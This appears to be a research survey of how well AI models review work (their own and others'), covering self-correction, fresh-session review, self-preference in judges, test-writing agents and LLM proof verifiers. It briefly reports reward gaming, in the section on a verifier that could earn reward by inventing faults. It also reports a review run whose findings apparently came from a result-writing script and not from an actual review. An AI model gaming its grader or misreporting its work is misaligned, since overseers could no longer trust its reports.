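Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) interprets this as a sign that models can correct themselves but ordinary text generation suppresses the ability. Tsui suggests the cause is training data with few examples of a writer stopping to correct an error. Reasoning models, which learn from whether their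 final answers are right, get much more practice at correcting errors, so the 64.5% is a poor guide to them.

The blind spot is also weaker evidence against self-review than it looks. An error in a user's message invites a reply, but a half-finished answer comes with no request to check it. Adding "Wait" removes most of the gap, even though the word doesn't indicate who made the error. The models seem to have lacked a cue to check, and a request to find the defects provides one. The blind spot is therefore a good reason to ask for a review, but it doesn't show whether the review needs a new session.

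### Same session or fresh session?

A reviewer can differ from the author in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can work in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, it can be a different model, or it can review the work without being told who wrote it. A fresh session of the same model differs in the first way and usually in the third.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of the session using the 30 Korean texts and 150 planted errors from the comparison of Claude with GPT-5.4. One error made a business-day calculator skip only Sundays, so it counted Saturdays as working days. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and did all the reviewing, under four conditions with three runs each.

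| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

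The paper's first version concluded that a fresh session with only the text beat all three alternatives and came first in every run. Song later rechecked the records and withdrew most of this. The fresh session had come first only in run 1, the only run the original tests used. In run 3 of the same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can confirm that they came from an actual review, and Song excluded that run.

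Without it, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review is 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Its lead over a fresh session with the original request is borderline (p = 0.057). Only its lead over a second same-session review remains significant (p = 0.004). Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session.

Even that conclusion depends heavily on run 1. The fresh session led the second same-session review by 18.5 points in run 1 and 2.5 in run 2, and the two were level in run 3, so run 1 accounts for almost 90% of the total lead. Each run averages 30 reviews, so a drop of 12 points from the first run to the second is rather large to be chance, and the conditions may have differed in some unrecorded way.

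F1 is also the wrong measure for a second review, whose purpose is to find what the first one missed. Song's later paper reports that in run 1, a first review and a second one in the same session together found 53 of the 150 errors (35%). Pairs of fresh-session reviews found between 30% and 43%, depending on the runs. These data show no clear advantage in pooled recall for the fresh session.

The kind of session hardly changed which errors Claude found either. The overlap (Jaccard index) between a fresh-session and a same-session review averaged 60%, about the same as between two same-session reviews (62%) and higher than between two fresh ones (52%). Fresh sessions did seem to reduce noise, with 3.1 reports per text that matched no planted error, against 4.2 in the same session. However, some of those reports may describe real defects that nobody planted. The same-session reviews were also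 in Korean while the fresh ones were mostly in English, which may have affected the automatic scoring.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, after the texts were finished, so the same-session reviewer was looking for errors it hadn't made. Someone who knows that Saturday isn't a working day can catch the calculator's fault in any session. Myers was worried about the misunderstanding that caused the author's error, and a planted error involves no such misunderstanding. A fresh session wouldn't necessarily remove a real misunderstanding, because a false belief from the model's training is there in every session. A fresh session can only help with what the model picked up from the conversation, such as an early wrong assumption that it kept building on.

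Fagan's reviewers could also question the author. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) let a fresh reviewer question the author and then review the text again. All four versions scored lower than a single fresh review, which had an F1 of 37.6%. But that score is close to the unusually high first run of the earlier experiment, whose other two runs averaged about 24%. If the single reviews scored high by chance, the questions may have done little harm.

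Using a different model as the reviewer has raised recall more than using a fresh session of the same model, though perhaps only because the second model was better at reviewing. But Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false reports by the GPT and Gemini reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, and 136 of those claimed that a feature or tool in Claude's text didn't exist. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search. A team that uses recently released tools should expect some false reports of this kind from a reviewer trained at a different time from the model that wrote the text.

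### Does it matter who wrote the work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others. The bias shows when a model keeps choosing its own answer where independent graders prefer a rival's. A high rate of choosing its own work isn't enough to show bias. If a model picks its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time, and the graders also prefer that model's answer 70% of the time, the model is simply right about how often its answer is better.

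The best recent models still produce work that a fair judge would reject. Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A model that approved its own work on these tasks would usually have been wrong.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own output and could strengthen it. In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), however, judges only slightly favoured stories by their own character or model family. The judges were models with different trained characters scoring the same stories, and their character did change the scores. Judges from the same model family as a story's author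 were no better than others at recognising the author's character.

Removing the author's name won't stop a model from favouring its own style, because it can do so without recognising the text as its own. Labels can also affect a model's judgement, though not always in the author's favour. In their comparison of debate and voting, Choi, Zhu and Li also tested the effect of showing debating models which answers were their own. For one model, the rate of switching to others' answers exceeded the rate of keeping its own by 0.608. Without the labels, the gap fell to 0.024, so the labels had been causing the model to defer to the other debaters.

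None of this measures missed defects. A model can rate its own design too highly and still detect a contradiction between two sections. Self-preference probably does more damage when a reviewer chooses between two versions or decides whether to accept work than when it lists faults with evidence for each. A sensible design would let a model search its own work for defects but leave the decision to accept it to someone else, much as Fagan left the final check to the moderator.

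### A model family audits its own specifications

Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a longer attempt at self-review in a working system. Seven Claude agents handled a company's backlog of more than 2,100 tickets. Each agent followed its own instruction file, and an eighth file set rules for all of them. Claude models had written these eight files, which totaled about 7,150 lines. Other Claude agents then checked the files against a seven-part checklist, which Claude had also written. It covered, for example, whether two agents used the same names for the data they exchanged.

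After each round Calboreanu fixed the reported defects and started another. The nine rounds took about five weeks and found 51 defects:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New defects | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A model family can therefore find plenty of defects in its own work. The most common type, with 12 cases, was an out-of-date ticket reference, which an agent can check without doubting its own reasoning. But the first round found less than a third of the eventual total, and anyone who stopped after round 4 because the low count made the files seem nearly clean would have missed 14 more defects.

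Later rounds kept finding defects partly because the agents were reading different material, not only because the review was repeated. Early on, each agent read a single file. Later agents read the file that produced some data together with the file that used it, and 14 of the 51 defects involved more than one file. Some fixes may also have introduced new defects. The experience at least supports changing what the reviewer reads before repeating the review.

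The files may still have had defects after the clean ninth round. Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two clean rounds in a row, which helps catch defects that one round misses by chance, but not those that Claude never recognises.

To look for such blind spots, Calboreanu gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI an artificial 114-line specification with five seeded defects. The 12 reviews together found all five. This test was too easy to show whether the other companies' models would have found anything new in the real files. Running those models once on the real files after round 9 would have been more informative.

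### What a fresh session gives up

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't know what the user and the author agreed. If the user asked for the median response time, but the author wrote a function that calculates the mean and described it that way, a reviewer who read only the function would see nothing wrong with using the mean. In Farrag's study, the single reviewer almost never caught a conflict with the drafting conversation until it could read that conversation.

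Yet in Song's experiment, reviewers who could see the original request did slightly worse, if anything. Withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude found 19% of the planted omissions without the request and 13% with it, although the request should help most with omissions. Song suggests that any material from the production session may anchor the reviewer to the author's view.

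The two studies' results probably differ because of what their extra material contained. Farrag's conversations included the exact decisions that the defects violated. Song's texts came from short, fixed requests, such as for a business-day calculator or a tutorial, and these requests presumably specified few of the details that the planted errors changed. Background material is useful when it contains information that the reviewer needs and can't get from the work itself.

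A fresh reviewer could get a list of the decisions without the rest of the conversation. For Farrag's chat-command design, the list might include "pending commands expire after 60 seconds" and "event logging doesn't write to disk during tests". The list should quote the user where possible. If the author writes it from memory, any misunderstanding of the user's request will appear in both the list and the work, so the reviewer will find that they match.

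A fresh reviewer may need the records of the experiment and the cited sources as well as the conversation. Song had fresh sessions review the Cross-Context Review paper itself. The first found 15 errors, including two critical mismatches between the abstract and the tables. A later session focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. But the published first version still said that the fresh session had ranked first in every run, and it credited *Self-Correction Bench* with figures that aren't in that paper. Song found these errors only by checking the records of each run and comparing every citation with its source.

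## Does building or running something beat reading instructions?

A reviewer can't compare every citation with its source without opening the sources. In the NASA experiment, testers couldn't finish without writing tests, nor designers without drafting a design. Perspectives may therefore have helped people mostly through the work they required, and little through the viewpoint itself. This idea is older than perspective-based reading, but experiments on people give it only weak support. For models, running tests helps when the tests are good and does harm when they are bad.

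### Questions that nobody can answer by skimming

Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, describe reviews of new flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft. They complain that reviewers in ordinary design reviews get far more documentation than they can read, and that anyone unsure what to look for can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. They therefore had the designers write questions, which the reviewers answered from the design documents.

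For each function in the design, one questionnaire included the question, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" A reviewer had to find those assumptions to answer, but could have said "yes" without looking if the question had been whether any existed. Other questions might require reviewers to write programs that use the functions.

One function reported whether the system was in a particular mode, and the design stated the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If the designers had left out that assumption, a reviewer looking for the function's assumptions should have wondered what it would report during a change.

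Each reviewer also had a viewpoint. Experts on a device checked whether the assumptions would hold for any likely replacement, while programmers checked whether the functions would let them use the device efficiently. A few people reviewed the design as a whole, in case the questionnaires missed something. Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts. Even with counts, nobody could tell whether the improvement came from the questions or the division of labour.

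### Separating the work from the viewpoint

Most of the later experiments have the same problem. Comparing a general checklist with a set of scenarios changes two things at once, as Lanubile, Mallardo and colleagues (2004) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*. Each scenario reader has fewer concerns to think about and also gets active guidance, meaning directions for working through the document.

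Lanubile and colleagues tested active guidance separately from perspective in an experiment with 43 graduate students at the University of Bari. Both techniques gave readers a perspective, but one used scenarios with active guidance and the other used checklists focused on the perspective. They found no evidence that the guidance affected how many defects the students found or how quickly they found them. The students preferred the checklists.

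This is the closest test of the idea in research on people, and its result counts against the idea. However, an experiment with 43 students could easily miss a moderate difference. Active guidance also differs slightly from requiring a product, because a reader can follow directions without producing anything.

Winkler, Biffl and Thurnher (2005), in *Investigating the Impact of Active Guidance on Design Inspection*, had 127 students in Vienna review a nine-page design for a taxi management system. One group used a general checklist. A second used a checklist with a set procedure, listing the requirements and system functions, ranking them by importance, and tracing each one through the design. A third traced use cases that experts had already ranked. The table shows average individual recall.

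| Defects | Number seeded | General checklist | Checklist with procedure | Ranked use cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial | 13 | 24.4% | 29.2% | 35.8% |
| Crucial and major | 28 | 26.3% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| All | 39 | 24.9% | 25.2% | 29.8% |

The procedure made almost no difference to total recall. Winkler and colleagues report that the 0.3-point gap is significant (p = 0.043), but this is hard to believe because individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The procedure may have shifted attention from minor defects to crucial ones, which would make sense because it begins by ranking the requirements.

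The group with ranked use cases did better, and all three groups spent about the same time. But the experts who ranked the use cases knew about the seeded defects, so their ranking may have pointed readers towards those defects.

Producing something also takes time that a reviewer could spend looking for defects. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues compared testers who worked from test cases with exploratory testers, who made up their tests as they went. The exploratory testers were more efficient and, by some measures, found more defects. Both groups ran the program, so the written test cases don't seem to have been what made testing useful.

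### Reading code and running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading with testing in an experiment with 42 advanced students and 32 professionals. Each person used three techniques, each on a different small program:

- **Code reading.** The reader builds up a description of the program from its parts and compares it with the specification, much as the code analysts at Bosch did later.
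- **Functional testing.** The tester makes up test cases from the specification, without seeing the code, and runs them.
- **Structural testing.** The tester sees only the code at first and makes up test cases that run every statement. The tester then gets the specification and checks the results against it.

The four programs contained 34 faults, some made by the original programmers and others seeded. The table shows the average share of each type that people found. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path, and an interface fault involves a wrong assumption about something outside the module. The last row overlaps with the others because faults of several types can involve missing code.

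| Type of fault | Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| All types | 34 | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Missing code | 10 | 56% | 61% | 39% |

Reading was clearly best for interface faults and functional testing for control faults, so a team that can do both probably should. But the interface result depends heavily on one program. Four of the 13 interface faults seem to come from a single misunderstanding about how that program marks the end of a list, and a reader who spots it once could easily find all four.

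Among the professionals, reading found 5.1 faults per program, functional testing 4.5 and structural testing 3.3. Reading also found faults almost twice as fast. The students did no better with reading than with functional testing. The professionals had mostly used functional testing in their work and believed it was the most effective technique, but they found more faults by reading.

The testers' inputs exposed only 68% of the faults on average, and the testers noticed only 70% of the exposed faults. The tests ran 97% of the statements on average, and testers who ran more statements didn't find more faults. A computer can compare results with expected values more reliably than a person can, but somebody still has to choose an input that exposes the fault and know what the right result is.

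The code readers in this experiment had to work out a description of the program, so it doesn't compare producing something with merely reading. It suggests that running a program isn't necessarily better than reading it in a demanding way. In an earlier experiment by Hetzel, readers did worse than functional testers, but they used a different reading method. That fits the idea that the work readers do matters, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

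### Searching for an input that separates two programs

A model reviewer can run code far more easily than a person can. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which two solutions to the same problem give different results. The model reads both programs, runs them on inputs it chooses, and then writes a small program that generates an input that makes their results differ.

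Suppose one version of the function that averages response times keeps times equal to the limit, and another drops them. Their results differ only if a response time equals the limit or another fault makes them differ. Random inputs may never include such a case, but a reviewer who reads both versions can try times of 100 and 500 with a limit of 500. A correct version that keeps the 500 returns 300, and one that drops it returns 100.

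Ma and colleagues used these inputs to choose among 64 candidate solutions to each of several hundred programming-contest problems. They ran every candidate on up to 512 inputs. On each input, each candidate that gave the most common output got a vote, and they selected the candidate with the most votes. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct when Qwen3-235B wrote the candidates.

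| Problem set | Candidate picked at random | Model-written tests (better of two methods) | Random inputs | Inputs from the trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| OJBench | 37.1% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 46.9% | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| Average | 50.1% | 55.1% | 56.1% | 59.5% |

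The verifier gained 9.4 points over picking a candidate at random, and random inputs account for 6.0 of those points. It beat random inputs by 3.5 points and model-written tests by 4.4. With candidates from a smaller model, it beat both by 3.7 points. Ma and colleagues also report gains of more than 30 points on the medium and hard problems in OJBench, but these are inconsistent with the overall gain of 11.5 points on the same set.

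Telling a model to search for such inputs wasn't enough to match the trained verifier. On LiveCodeBench and OJBench, two untrained models given the same task did about as well as random inputs, although they used fewer inputs. A reviewer's skill at the task therefore matters too.

These scores measure how well the method chooses between solutions, not what share of defects it finds. The voting also fails if most candidates make the same mistake. But the search can expose a defect that existing tests miss. In one contest problem, two solutions had passed the official tests, but on an input from the verifier one gave 159 and the other 167. The solution that gave 167 had ignored a rule about which numbers a player may remove.

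### One agent writes the tests and another the repair

Myers warned that an author who misunderstood the task may test for the wrong result. If the author forgets that the function for averaging response times should sometimes return None, the code and its test might both use 0, and the test would pass.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by giving testing and repair to different agents. The test agent sees a bug report and the faulty code, and writes a test that must fail on that code. The repair agent writes a fix without the test, then can revise it up to five times using the test's output, but can't change the test. In one example from the web framework Django, the first fix skipped a required check when a list was empty. The test failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

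The table shows the share of bugs repaired on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Both agents use the same Qwen model. A test counts as valid if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Bugs repaired, untrained repair agent | Bugs repaired, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
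| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained test agent lowered the untrained repair agent's repair rate by 3.9 points compared with using no tests, presumably because bad tests led it to change good repairs. Tests from the trained test agent raised the rate by 2.9 points. When both agents were trained, the rate was 11.4 points higher than the untrained repair agent's rate without tests, but 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent, before it saw any test. The trained pair also used more computation.

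The ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, mainly concern training. A repair agent with ordinary training reached 70.3% when it used the trained agent's tests, compared with 72.6% for one that had practised revising its work in response to tests. Practising with model-written tests instead of the benchmark's own gave 70.9%. None of these comparisons includes a single agent that writes both the test and the repair, so they don't show whether separating the roles helps. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the two agents can still share a misunderstanding.

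Good tests may still cover too little. GPT-5.6's tests raised its own repair rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Bugs in SWE-bench Pro typically involve more behaviours that need testing, but each set of generated tests focused on one.

A reviewer can also attempt a fix and test the original program against it, which greatly reduced wrong rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment.

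### What running the code can't reveal

A test written from a design can't reveal that the design conflicts with what the user asked for, such as by setting the wrong expiry time for pending chat commands. If nobody wrote down that the program needs an audit log, no test will check for one. Basili and Selby's results don't cover such defects, because their study included only faults in the code.

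Some defects also have no effect until circumstances change. Parnas and Weiss give the example of a design that assumes exactly two sources of altitude information. The program may work until someone adds another altimeter. A reviewer could find this assumption by trying to write the code for a third source, even before there is anything to run.

Building something can therefore expose defects that running the program can't. The tester notices the missing bank code in the bank teller requirements while writing the test, before there is any program to run.

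### A comparison that would test the idea

A reasonable hypothesis is that reviewers find more defects when they have to hand in something they can't produce without using the work under review, whatever viewpoint they take. Four prompts would test this on a design document:

| Viewpoint | No required product | Required product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Find the defects in this design. | Find the defects in this design. Hand in a test for each behaviour, quoting the passage that gives the expected result. |
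| Tester | You are a tester. Find the defects in this design. | You are a tester. Find the defects in this design. Hand in a test for each behaviour, quoting the passage that gives the expected result. |

If the benefit comes from the work, both prompts in the right-hand column should do better than those to their left, and adding "You are a tester" should make little difference. If it comes from the viewpoint, the bottom row should do better in both columns. Designers of persona systems most need the comparison within the bottom row, because it keeps the viewpoint the same and changes only what the reviewer must produce.

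Writing tests uses more text, so the reviewers in the left column should be allowed the same total amount, perhaps by writing extra reviews that are then pooled. The experimenters should also check that the tests exist and match the document. If the reviewers were given code instead of a design, a third column could be added for reviewers who run their tests, which would separate the benefit of writing a test from the benefit of seeing its result. The seeded defects should include some that no test would expose, such as the assumption of two altitude sources, because a reviewer busy writing tests might overlook them.

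## Do the findings carry over to mathematical proofs?

Some of the findings carry over. Specific guidance about what to look for helps with proofs at least as much as with code, and several reviews together catch more flawed proofs than a single review. But running tests helps much less, because a proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true.

A proof with one false step doesn't establish its conclusion until someone repairs it, whereas a program with one bad line may still give the right result for most inputs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong assertion, the rest of an argument can still follow correctly from it. A reviewer who checks only that each step follows from the one before may therefore find one fault or none in twenty pages.

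### A true theorem with a faulty proof

This short proof claims that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3.

1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 4.
3. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3. It isn't p, so the product is divisible by 3.
4. The product is even and divisible by 3, so it is divisible by 6.
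5. The product is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

Step 5 uses a false rule, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. Testing the theorem cannot reveal this error, because the theorem is true and every prime from 5 up gives a multiple of 24. For example, 5, 7 and 11 give 24, 48 and 120. A correct proof would use the fact that one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8. The product is also divisible by 3, and since 8 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 24.

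Step 3 doesn't explain why p isn't divisible by 3, but any reader can fill that gap. Other faults make a proof invalid. For example, 8 and 6 both divide p² − 1, but someone who multiplied them in the same way would conclude that p² − 1 is always divisible by 48, which is false for p = 5. Telling a harmless gap from a fatal one can take as much mathematics as writing the proof.

An open-ended reviewer might get the prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which asks for "logical errors, incorrect steps, or unclear reasoning". The reviewer could well spot the fault in step 5, but could also try a few primes, see that the theorem holds and stop looking. A checklist might have the reviewer check whether the proof covers every case and uses all its assumptions, and this proof does both. An item about whether two divisors share a factor would lead the reviewer to the fault, but only someone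 who had seen this mistake before would think to include it.

A step-by-step reviewer writes down the general rule behind each step, then either justifies it or looks for a counterexample. For step 5, the rule is that a number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab. The number 12 is a counterexample because it is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24, which anyone can check in a few seconds.

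### Graders with a marking scheme

Competition graders use a marking scheme, which lists what a proof must establish and how many points each part is worth. This is a checklist written for a single problem by someone who knows a solution. A scheme for the theorem above might give two points for showing that the product is divisible by 8, and a grader who looked for that step in the faulty proof wouldn't find it.

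In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much a marking scheme and a reference solution help models grade proofs. Three models wrote 435 proofs for 145 competition problems, and five experts graded them from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Six models then graded the proofs with the scheme, a reference solution, both or neither. The table shows the average difference in points between a model's grade and the experts' grade, so lower is better.

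| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. With neither, all six models scored proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. This was mainly a problem with bad proofs. With neither aid, o3 scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too high.

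Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the material the grader is given. Their results don't really support this for the five reasoning models (all except GPT-4o). With the scheme alone, the best and worst of those five differ by only 0.28 points, whereas adding the scheme to a bare prompt reduced each model's error by at least 0.6.

This is a much clearer benefit than general checklists gave people or models reviewing code, probably because the scheme contains information that the grader would otherwise have to work out. But the experts had graded with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a scheme for each problem that differed from the experts', its grades moved further from theirs. So some of the improvement comes from agreeing with the experts about what each step is worth rather than from finding more errors.

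The wording of the instructions mattered less. A grader's error changed by less than 0.2 points whether it was told to apply the scheme flexibly, told to apply it strictly or given hardly any guidance. The strongest grader, o3, did best with the flexible version, and the two weaker models in this comparison did best with the strict one. Weaker reviewers may need a procedure more, as some NASA developers' comments suggested, but these gaps are small.

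Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found a much smaller benefit. They made 48 proofs by putting errors into the reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 when given only the problem and the proof, and no model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

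On average, that extra material raised agreement by only 0.06. This is surprising because the flawed proofs were altered copies of the solutions the graders had been given. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead. The test used only six problems, so the results may depend on a few awkward proofs.

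### Which errors get past a model?

A reviewer can grade a proof correctly for the wrong reason, so some benchmarks test whether it can locate the first error. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores a reviewer separately on recognising that a proof is flawed and on naming the exact step where it fails. A reviewer who rejected the divisibility proof because of the gap in step 3 would be right on the first measure and wrong on the second.

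Models differ a lot in how they trade false rejections against missed errors. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly 90% of the accepted invalid proofs had reasoning or structural errors, from which the paper concludes that models struggle to examine an argument as a whole. However, its category of reasoning errors includes false claims and miscalculations, which are often visible in a single step.

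AI verifiers seem to be particularly weak at catching missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a manual check of 17 solutions on which a verifier and GPT-5.4 had disagreed. The verifier was wrong about 13 of them, including 10 that it had accepted even though they left out an important step. Most of these solutions used an approach that could plausibly have worked, which may be why the verifier accepted them.

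Reviewers of research papers usually have no marking scheme, because there is no other solution to base one on. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put 357 errors, some of them mathematical, into 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Marking instructions never made nearly as large a difference in the competition experiments, though the scores aren't directly comparable.

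### Reject the proof if anyone objects

One real error invalidates a proof, so several reviewers don't need to agree on it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) have a model check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error. In the simplest version, every check covers the whole proof with the same instructions, which is pooled open-ended review. A second version splits the proof into short pieces and tells the model to concentrate on one piece in each check. A third, called progressive, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error.

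The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems that people had graded. The progressive version made up to seven checks per proof. (The 66% follows from the other scores in the paper.)

| Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 66% | 8.3% |
| Progressive checks | 81.6% | 15.0% |

Taking a majority vote among repeated checks made almost no difference. With a similar amount of computation, the progressive version did better than repeating the same whole-proof check. This is one of the few results in which giving reviewers different assignments beat repeating a review. But the assignments differ only in where the reviewer looks, so they aren't perspectives.

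Huang and colleagues then read some of the rejected proofs that the benchmark had labelled correct.

| Model | Real error that the graders missed | Minor flaw | Groundless complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, it rejected only about 3% of the supposedly correct proofs for no reason. The researchers were judging the output of their own method, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. Still, the striking contrast with Qwen suggests that pessimistic checking suits strong models much better than weak ones.

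Passing all the checks doesn't make a proof safe to rely on. Suppose a model attempts hard problems and only 100 of its 1,000 proofs are correct. At the rates in the first table, a single check would accept 92 correct proofs and about 305 flawed ones. Progressive checks would accept 85 correct proofs and about 166 flawed ones. That is a big improvement, but about two thirds of the accepted proofs would still be wrong.

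The checks can also guide revision. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points when it answered the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad directly. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 identical checks, and 22 with progressive checks, which used about a quarter fewer tokens. Six problems are too few to say much about the gap between 17 and 22, especially as four of those five points came from one problem.

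### Complaints that are themselves wrong

The more often a model checks a proof, the more likely it is to report an error that isn't there. If each check had an independent 3% chance of rejecting a correct proof, at least one of 64 checks would reject it 86% of the time. Anyone who uses that many checks needs a way to remove false complaints.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check proofs. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It works without a reference solution or a marking scheme specific to the problem. In training, its reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's.

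Under this reward, the verifier could get full marks on a proof that deserved 0 by giving the right score and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the faults it reported were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier was used both to train the verifier and to measure the improvement, the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

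The two kinds of checking eventually replaced human labels for new training proofs:

1. The verifier analyses a proof many times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a fault several times. The analysis counts only if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

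This is pooled open-ended review followed by a filter. The search keeps a fault even if only a few analyses find it, and a majority vote is then used to judge whether a particular complaint is true. Voting makes more sense for checking a complaint than for searching, because the meta-verifier has a specific place to look.

For its hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and kept revising until a proof passed every check or it had completed 16 rounds. It solved five of the six Olympiad problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed the results. They are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, and the main results don't include a false-rejection rate. The model judged its own proofs too leniently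 until training rewarded it for reporting their faults.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) builds a similar filter into a step-by-step procedure. An agent tries to derive each step in detail and marks it as verified or flawed. A flaw counts only if the agent confirms it on a second look. On a set of 21 difficult proofs, the agent remained vulnerable to proofs that presented unfamiliar false facts in a rigorous form because, like the developers who trusted MD5, it lacked the relevant knowledge.

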